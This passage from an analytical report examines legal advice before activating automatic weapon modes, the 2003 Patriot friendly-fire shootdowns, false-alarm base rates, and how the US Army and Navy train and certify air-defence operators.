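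For urgent strikes, an article in The Cove suggests a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether the unit can verify the target as lawful without relying on the AI and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The article presents the script as a prompt for discussion, not a tested procedure. Even this short version requires a pause for someone to answer.

Automatic mode has no such pause. The lawyer has to give advice before activation, when there is still time to change something. Useful advice would deal with questions like these:

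- What else could cross the area while the mode is on, and would the settings match it?
- Which rule of engagement permits each setting?
- Who will be watching, and can that person stop an engagement in time?
- Which events would end the approval?

A lawyer would probably answer with a set of conditions. For example, the lawyer might advise that automatic fire on eastern bearings is lawful for 30 minutes while the air route is closed, and that the captain must switch to manual if the route reopens. Such advice also leaves a record, so an inquiry can later establish what the captain knew.

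### Whether precautions can come before activation

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Shooting down an incoming aircraft counts as an attack because Article 49 defines attacks as violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence". For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", a slightly less demanding standard according to the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol.

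These precautions are meant to protect civilians. They do not protect the friendly jet with the damaged transponder, whose pilot has to rely on the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety procedures. A mode can therefore satisfy Article 57 and still seriously endanger the side using it.

The text of the article gives some support to approval in advance, because it covers people who plan an attack. "Feasible" means what is practicable at the time, and a crew with a few seconds left cannot practicably investigate each track. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, rejected calls to ban autonomous weapons as such and favoured regulating their use under existing law. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the US Navy's 2022 law handbook takes the similar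 position that the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in a weapon that complies with the rules for all weapons.

The duty to cancel an attack is hard to fulfil if the crew has left the weapon to work alone, because they will not see, for example, that the target is an airliner. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the law requires human judgment about the particular circumstances. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, the user must make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits, and wants a treaty to impose them.

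Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If the whole half hour in automatic mode is one attack, the officer can take most precautions before turning the switch. If each launch is a separate attack, someone arguably has to verify each target, which only a supervisor able to follow every track could do.

The gap is narrower in practice than in argument. The ICRC acknowledges that forces now typically use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor. The sea-skimming settings in the earlier example could pass the ICRC's test if the captain kept traffic out of the area. The higher ceiling would make every airliner on the route a possible target, so advance approval would be adequate only if the route were closed or someone checked each track before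 the weapon fired.

### Evidence on whether legal advice works

For a 2010 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, the law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed US military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She concluded that they could encourage legal compliance when they worked closely with the troops but kept their own chain of command and professional standards. In *The War Lawyers* (2020), the geographer Craig Jones drew on interviews with American and Israeli military lawyers and argued that their advice also enabled strikes by giving commanders legal grounds for them.

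Both findings can be true, since helping a commander find a lawful way to attack is part of a lawyer's job. But the evidence is largely lawyers' accounts of their own work, and neither author measured how many unlawful attacks their advice prevented. The research concerns ground operations and air strikes, where a lawyer may have minutes or days to advise, so it offers little direct evidence about legal advice on automatic air defence.

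### US lawyers and rules since 2025

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters he did not want them to pose "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". That September, the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military and civilian lawyers to work temporarily as immigration judges, which could leave fewer to advise commanders.

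US law bars Defense Department staff from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers. Replacing those lawyers does not necessarily break that law, but it can still influence their successors. A junior lawyer who has seen senior ones removed as potential roadblocks may hesitate to tell a captain that a weapon's settings are too wide. This concern is reasonable, but there is no public evidence that the removals have changed advice on any automatic weapon.

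Hegseth has also promised looser rules. In September 2025, he told generals and admirals at Quantico that he wanted "maximum lethality" and rejected "stupid rules of engagement", a phrase he repeated in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. The underlying concern is legitimate because troops who hesitate can die, and even the 2005 standing rules call for wording and training that avoid hesitation.

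However, an automatic weapon doesn't hesitate, so looser rules would affect it in other ways, by allowing a higher ceiling, a wider area or fewer methods of identification. Messages that set out supplementary US rules are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether commanders have made any of these changes.

In June 2026, an unnamed defence official responded to concerns about human control in a statement to NOTUS. The official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's directive, which permits autonomous weapons, unless "critical operational decisions" includes the decision to switch them on. The second claim covers who should be held responsible for a mistake, but not whether those people will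 have clear rules and a lawyer who feels free to object.

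## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Soldiers were formally in control of the launchers in both shootdowns. Several inquiries examined why they fired, so the public record is unusually clear about how much control they had in practice.

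The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Both shootdowns began when Patriot displays showed a missile that did not exist.

### The Tornado, March 23

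At 2:48 a.m. local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from both countries' personnel.

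Patriot's computer classifies a track as a missile from its flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an IFF query. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types that exist worldwide, not just those Iraq might fire. The Tornado met these criteria as it started down toward the base, and the battery crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

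The Patriot crew queried the track and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Its encrypted reply, Mode 4, had worked when ground crew tested it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

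The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was isolated. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

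Scharre (2016) states in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each launch. This fits the British account, in which the crew had about one minute to decide and then launched the missile. They fired on their own authority under the self-defence rule for anti-radiation missiles, and the board found that they had followed it.

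Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But a crew that believed a missile was homing in on its radar would have thought waiting was likely to get them killed.

The Tornado's crew had followed the published speed and height for their return. The planners who wrote that procedure had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or which way they could fire. Another procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help a crew who didn't know theirs had failed.

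### The F-16, March 24

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board records that the Americans in the air took the battery for an enemy missile site. Like the Patriot crew the night before, the pilot had a warning of attack, little time and a mistaken belief about who posed the threat.

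The battery may have locked on in preparation for firing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported, but a lock-on does not prove that a launch was coming. In Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth recounts that Patriot radars locked on to allied aircraft often enough that some aircrews dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and made frantic calls to radar aircraft to get the battery to break off.

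StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) is the only account of the battery's mode. It reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, and only the pilot could intervene. This source is weak evidence for such a striking claim. The public accounts also omit how the computer had classified the F-16, whether the aircraft's IFF was working and which rule the pilot relied on.

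### The F/A-18, April 2

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

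Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position and the troops under its protection. According to US Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the soldiers "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

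The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. The new arrangement had merged the decision to prepare with the decision to fire, so the system fired once a launcher came up to ready.

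Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In the passage of the summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery only "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. The summary adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but does not explain how.

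It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the soldiers mistook White's jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false missile track. In the same account, the interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. The battalion's data recorders were broken, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), so the question may never be answered. None of these accounts gives the state of White's IFF. The crew would not have expected a reply from a ballistic missile in any case, because ballistic missiles don't carry transponders.

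Riggs was a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion and later pieced together the engagement from unnamed sources. They told him that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display then showed the second F/A-18 in White's pair as a missile. That battery received an order to launch, but it had more time because it was farther back, and its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The second jet returned safely.

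Riggs also reports that the Patriots were at "weapons free", in the sense that a battalion could fire without higher approval. In doctrine, that would be delegated engagement authority, not a weapons control status. Either way, the battalion was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles, so it needed no special permission to engage what it saw.

### Who could have stopped the launches

The Tornado crew and the tactical director can each be measured against the four conditions for holding someone responsible.

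| Condition | Battery crew, Tornado | Tactical director, F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, under the self-defence rule | Yes, to keep the launchers on standby |
| Knowledge | No; broad criteria, no wider picture, no training on false alarms | No; false missile track, and the automatic setting unknown or forgotten |
| Time | About one minute | Seconds |
| Means | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes before the order; almost none after it |

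In both cases, the operators lacked knowledge they needed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to veto the engagement, but all the information in front of them and all their training supported firing. In the F/A-18 case, the director did not know that there was a decision to make.

An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The timing supports that view. White radioed that he could see the missiles launch, and they destroyed the jet less than ten seconds later, according to his father. In that time the director would have had to doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed, then get an abort command to the right battery. The order to ready the launchers is easier to criticize, since anyone giving it should have known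 which mode the batteries were in. But commanders had chosen to combine standby launchers with automatic fire, and that safeguard worked only if every director remembered the firing mode while under attack.

The operators had far less time to decide than those who chose the worldwide missile criteria, those who sent a battery to war ahead of its communications equipment, and those who planned return routes without regard to the batteries. Much of the danger was also known. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, notes that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

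Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and said nobody had been charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For the F/A-18, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommended reprimand was apparently not issued. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. White's widow sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, in 2007, according to a Reuters story listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*.

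It was fair to spare the crews, given what they knew. But the published findings on the Tornado list causes such as "classification criteria" and "airspace control measures" without naming the people who set them. As a result, nobody was answerable for the outcome, even though many people had duties that bore on it.

### How a rare error becomes a likely one

Even a very accurate classifier produces false alarms if it looks at enough friendly aircraft:

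expected false alarms = friendly sorties × chance of a false classification per sortie

The Defense Science Board reported 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days, or about 1,370 a day. This total is plausible, since UPI (2003) reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day. If each sortie had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false classification, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be about four false alarms on average (41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1).

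How far a crew should believe an alarm depends on how many real weapons of that kind the enemy fires:

share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

| Type of alarm | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, with the nine that Patriot engaged | 9 | 4.1 | 69% |
| Anti-radiation missile, if the enemy fires one | 1 | 4.1 | 20% |
| Anti-radiation missile, if the enemy has none | 0 | 4.1 | 0% |

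The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row a crew that trusts it will be wrong every time. The Ministry of Defence says the criteria should have been much tighter given the known Iraqi threat, though it does not say that Iraq had no anti-radiation missiles. If intelligence officers are confident that the enemy has no such weapon, switching off that classification gives up almost no protection. Commanders could not switch off the ballistic missile classification, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles.

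Counting sorties probably understates the problem, because one aircraft can pass several radars. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 200 false alarms, and limiting them to four would require a rate of 1 in 500,000. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 300, only about 3 percent of ballistic missile alarms were real, although several radars may have shown the same false track and some of the tracks appeared before the war.

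Patriot's error rate also depends on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent that Army investigators called unacceptable, according to Scharre. Measured against sorties, the rate was 1 in 20,500. The rate per sortie is more useful for judging a pilot's risk on one flight, while the rate per engagement is more relevant to a crew about to fire. Ding gives a rate of 25 percent by counting the F-16 incident as a twelfth engagement, although the Patriot did not fire in it.

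### Competing explanations

US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the British Tornado to its failed transponder. The British board accepted that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned the American Patriot system.

IFF failure explains the Tornado shootdown well, but it is a doubtful explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. But some transponders will always fail, so if the rules let crews fire partly because an aircraft doesn't answer IFF, a crew will eventually kill a friendly pilot. The British board made a similar point when it found that the self-defence rules were not robust enough.

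The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated because links between units were missing, and the Defense Science Board wanted air defence systems to share far more information. But in the F/A-18 case, the links worked and spread the mistake. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. A second report adds nothing if the same interference caused both. It would be excellent confirmation if the errors were independent, since two errors with a 1 in 10,000 chance each would coincide once in 100 million times. A different kind of evidence, such as a flight plan or the target's speed, would have been more useful than a report from another Patriot radar.

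Training also played a part. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot false alarms. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, as worrying about "unwarranted trust in automation". But training did not make the error inevitable, since the battery that spared the second F/A-18 presumably had similar training and had time to look.

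Ding traces the problem to procurement. The Army and Raytheon developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence that brought in operators near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. This explains well why faults found in tests were still present during the war, but not why nobody loaded the codes or why equipment was still in transit.

Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Ding objects that most of the causes of the Tornado shootdown were known and preventable, but accepts the idea more readily for the F/A-18, where the false track was harder to foresee. Yet even that hazard had appeared weeks earlier, in February, when Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait. A missile symbol appeared, and a Raytheon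 employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion therefore had good reason to expect that Patriot might hit a friendly aircraft, though nobody could have predicted which one.

### The Army's defence of Patriot

Despite the two shootdowns, Patriot had substantial success against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Riggs reported that a battery shot down a missile over Kuwait on March 20, and that commanders credited the battery with protecting some 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

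Critics thought the praise was excessive. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information points out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot failed against low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly conceded the first point, but argued that the missiles were still fairly demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemical warheads. Its task force heard briefings from the Army and Raytheon but published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the scoring.

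Even if all nine intercepts succeeded, they justify high automation against ballistic missiles and little else. No ballistic missile was involved when the crew fired at the Tornado. The task force called Patriot's operating philosophy a poor match for the war, because the system was designed for heavy missile attacks but faced nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights.

### What changed afterwards

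The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then needed specific permission for each engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. It protected pilots but put the troops the batteries were defending at greater risk. Luckily for those troops, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

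The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, sharing more information between air defence systems and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. In Britain, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command called for every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the British recommendations was under way. The two British measures would have addressed the Tornado's fault by alerting the crew, who could then have used the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

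The Army added oversight to its engagement decisions and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught operators how to question the computer's classification instead of simply accepting it. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. But a year later, Hawley wrote that tests of Patriot software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. He added that training had not become substantially longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

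## Training and certifying operators of automated air defence

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had completed its training and still believed a false missile warning. Training is instruction and practice, and certification is a formal finding that a person or crew meets a standard. Supervising an automated weapon also requires judging when the machine is wrong, and a crew can complete its training and hold a current certificate without having that skill.

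### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense requires each service to establish and periodically review training and procedures for its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Operators and commanders must learn what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The display must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 without realizing that they would fire needed this information.

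The Pentagon's directive requires each service to certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Read literally, this wording allows a service to certify operators who completed the training but cannot do the job. The directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or expiry date. For weapons that go through senior review, the standard is stricter, and the service must demonstrate that the training allows operators to exercise judgment. A Patriot battery defending an air base is exempt from that review, so the standard for its crew depends mostly on the Army.

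### How a Patriot crew qualifies

After basic training, a soldier who will operate Patriot's consoles takes an Army course of about 20 weeks, then joins a battalion and works through twelve numbered stages called gunnery tables. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes how one battalion organized the tables.

| Stage | Deadline after joining the unit | Simulated air battle |
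|---|---|---|
| Tables I–IV, basic skills | 90 days | Low intensity (level 5) |
| Tables V–VIII, crew skills | 180 days | Medium intensity (level 11) |
| Tables IX–XII, advanced crew skills | 270 days | High intensity (level 16) |

In the first four tables, soldiers learn to set up the equipment, recognize the symbols on the display and explain what each switch does. From Table V on, they train as a crew, which in this battalion consisted of a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. The unit records the date each person and crew passes.

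Table VIII matters most because it qualifies a Patriot unit to deploy, as a battalion's master evaluator explained in the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*. It covers choosing and occupying a site, communications, maintenance and managing an air battle. Units typically repeat it twice a year, according to the U.S. Army's *4-3 ADA Conducts Certification Training*. The Army still uses it, and ShirleyJones (2025) calls it an "intermediate-level" certification in *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII*. The Army therefore allows units to deploy before they complete the advanced tables.

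The battalion's task list gives the same seven tasks for Tables VIII and XII. Five concern reconnaissance, moving, setting up, reloading missiles and running a command post. The other two are operations against "hostile aircraft" and against ballistic missiles. No task in any of the twelve tables covers either recognizing a friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabelled or switching out of automatic mode. The list does not describe the content of the simulated battles, which may have included both. Sample forms attached to the programme are dated 1994, so the list may predate the 2003 war.

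Recent Army publicity still emphasizes the physical work. *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance* (2026), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes Table VIII as improving rapid movement, setup and teardown. A photograph in Neff's *Train as you Fight* (2017) shows soldiers reloading a launcher during Table XII. These skills are much easier to photograph than a decision not to fire, but they also matter because a battery that moves too slowly may not survive.

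A test could measure that decision, but evaluators would have to include mislabelled friendly aircraft and count how many the crew fires at, as well as how many missiles it destroys. If they count only destroyed missiles, a crew that accepts every recommendation to fire will get a perfect mark.

A few such tracks would not be enough:

chance of passing = (1 − chance of accepting a wrong label) ^ number of wrong labels in the test

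A crew that accepts one wrong label in ten would pass a test containing three wrong labels 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Evaluators would need 22 wrong labels to have a 90 percent chance of catching that crew. They would also have to mix in correctly labelled missiles, or crews would learn that holding fire is always the right answer.

### How an Aegis crew qualifies

The US Navy certifies individuals, then ships, then groups of ships. Sailors who maintain and operate Aegis, many of whom train at Dahlgren, Virginia, can spend more than a year in technical schools. Officers who will direct a ship's weapons take a tactical course, but they become tactical action officers only when the captain judges them ready and appoints them.

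The crew then trains together for about six months in what the Navy calls the basic phase. Specialists from outside the ship assess the crew in separate areas, including air warfare, and its superiors grant a certification in each. The crew next takes part in more advanced exercises with other ships. Before a carrier group deploys, it completes a large exercise at sea, and the fleet commander decides whether to certify it.

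Since 2015 the Navy has also had a centre for surface warfare tactics. In courses lasting several months, it trains selected officers as warfare tactics instructors, some of whom specialize in air and missile defence. The instructors then teach crews, help run advanced exercises and write tactics. The Navy therefore has people whose job is to know how Aegis behaves, which should help crews question the system.

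The readiness cycle lasts about three years, but certifications can lapse when crews are too busy to train. In 2017 the GAO found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. The ships had continued to operate, although certification limits risk only if the Navy keeps uncertified crews in port.

The Navy restricts most details of its air defence scenarios and scoring, so outsiders cannot tell from a current certificate whether earning it required a crew to spot a mislabelled friendly aircraft or leave Auto-Special, the automatic firing setting. An inquiry into the 2024 *Gettysburg* shootdown found failures in training.

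### What Hawley found in Patriot units

Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence chief, read the inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns and suspected a human problem. He asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley and colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people around the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, and watching Patriot crews train and operate.

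Hawley's team concluded that the Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught soldiers to set up a launcher. Crews practised a fixed sequence until they could perform it quickly, and the Army judged them by whether they completed it. The Army's board of inquiry had criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" trained to so limited a standard. That standard was Table VIII, which the team's interviewees compared to a learner's permit.

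Hawley and Mares use a model by the psychologist Gary Klein to explain why drills fail in unusual situations. Under time pressure, experts usually notice cues, recognize a familiar pattern, recall what worked before and quickly imagine whether it would work now, rather than listing and comparing options. This method is fast and usually accurate, but it depends on the patterns a person has learned. An operator who has practised only with real missiles will mistake a false missile track for a real one.

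The Army's confidence in automatic mode made this worse. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use the mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it. According to Hawley, the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later, he recalls, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

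The team examined Patriot training again in 2005 and 2006, when a unit was preparing to test software meant to fix problems from the war. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. This is the most direct evidence in Hawley's work that completing a training programme does not ensure that operators can do the job. The Army had already been told about the problem by then.

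Hawley's evidence is limited to interviews, documents and observation, with no comparison group of crews trained differently. Hawley and Mares publish no scores from the test unit, so readers cannot tell how far the unit fell short. The researchers also knew how the 2003 engagements had ended. However, they worked for the Army and had little to gain from embarrassing it, and the board of inquiry reached a similar view of the training.

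### How much practice expertise takes

Hawley and Mares use the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work (about 48 hours a week). The comparison cases below come from Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006).

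| Path | Time | Most hours possible at 48 a week | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot crew, Table VIII | 180 days | 1,230 | 25% |
| US Patriot crew, Table XII | 270 days | 1,850 | 37% |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | 6,470 | 129% |
| US air traffic controller, en route centres | 28–40 months | 5,840–8,340 | 117–167% |

Norman's rule counts all relevant preparation, so the soldier's 20-week course totals 960 hours. Including those hours brings the figure in Table XII to 56 percent. This assumes that soldiers spend every working hour practising, but they also stand guard, repair trucks and do paperwork.

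The American and Israeli paths differ strikingly in length, but Hawley and Mares give no error rates for Israeli crews, so the difference does not show how much safer the longer path is. The 5,000-hour rule was not derived from Patriot operators either, so a crew with 4,000 hours of good practice could well outperform one with 6,000 hours of dull practice. The rule is best used as a warning that nine months in a unit is unlikely to produce an expert.

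Staff turnover adds to the problem. If each member of a three-person crew stays for 18 months, the crew loses someone every six months on average. A new member may know the equipment well but not how the others talk under pressure, or who is likely to speak up when a track looks wrong.

### Hawley's remedies and what the Army adopted

Hawley and Mares recommend that crews first master ordinary air battles and then train on confusing ones that include surprises they have not been briefed on. Replaying the 2003 shootdowns would not be enough, because the next error will look different. A scenario also loses its value after about three uses with the same group, since trainees recognize it and start to game it. Instructors need recent experience of the job, and after each exercise they should tell trainees which decisions were wrong and why.

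They would also let crews advance when they are competent instead of on a fixed date, and they argue that the Army must not confuse being certified with being qualified. For units that cannot keep crews together, they suggest borrowing from aviation, where crews train in communication and coordination. An Army study of helicopter crews in the 1990s found that such training worked as well as keeping the same crews together. The training may be the most practical of their ideas, because it doesn't require the Army to change how it moves people between jobs.

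The Army's changes to Patriot training after 2003 covered part of this programme. The U.S. Army's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* attributes the need for an advanced course to experiences reported during the 2003 war and to feedback from commanders. Only selected students attend, so the course can produce experts for units to learn from, but it does not raise the standard every crew must meet.

In 2017, Hawley regarded most of the changes as additions to the old curriculum. The Army had not adopted the new approaches he and others recommended. He contrasted Patriot units with air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, where people stay alert to small signs of trouble. Some of these had to build their own subcultures, often at odds with the larger organization. The Army may find such subcultures hard to accept because it wants interchangeable soldiers.

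His confidence in training had also declined. In 2007 he and Mares wrote as though enough of the right practice could produce crews able to supervise Patriot. Ten years later he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". He still favoured high automation against large missile attacks. If he is right about supervision, a certificate can show that a crew is better prepared than before but cannot show that it will supervise the system reliably.

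### Does organization explain the difference between the Army and the Navy?

Patriot and Aegis can automate much the same steps, from identifying a track to launching a missile. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from a Georgetown University research centre, argues that the US Army and Navy nevertheless prepared their operators differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training encouraged trust in the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

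The accidents fit this account in one respect. The Army Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the computer's mistaken output and approved a launch. Aboard the Navy's *Vincennes* in 1988, the crew failed to use correct information from Aegis, reporting a descending military aircraft when the system showed an airliner climbing.

The evidence about Navy training is weaker. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy manual as proof that sailors learned to doubt their equipment, because it warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. But the same passage tells them that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That assumption can get a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder shot down. Another quoted passage urges sailors to train "until actions become almost second nature", which sounds much like the drills for which investigators criticized the Army.

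Timing also complicates the comparison between the Army and the Navy in 2003. Hawley and Mares report that the Navy rethought its training after the *Vincennes* disaster and spent more than ten years on research. It concluded that Aegis crews needed deep technical knowledge, practice in adapting to the unexpected and team training. The contrast between the services may therefore reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster more than a lasting difference in culture.

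The two weapons also did different jobs. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio" that Patriot crews faced in 2003. A Navy crew in the same crowded sky, with the same broad missile criteria, might have made the same mistake. To separate the effects of organization from those of circumstance, researchers would need to give crews from both services the same tracks, displays and time limits. CSET's comparison shows that two services can govern similar machines in different ways, and it makes a reasonable case that this affects how much operators trust the machines. It does not show that the Navy's approach leads to fewer wrong shots, and CSET concludes that neither approach is fail-safe.

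### Design faults that training cannot fix

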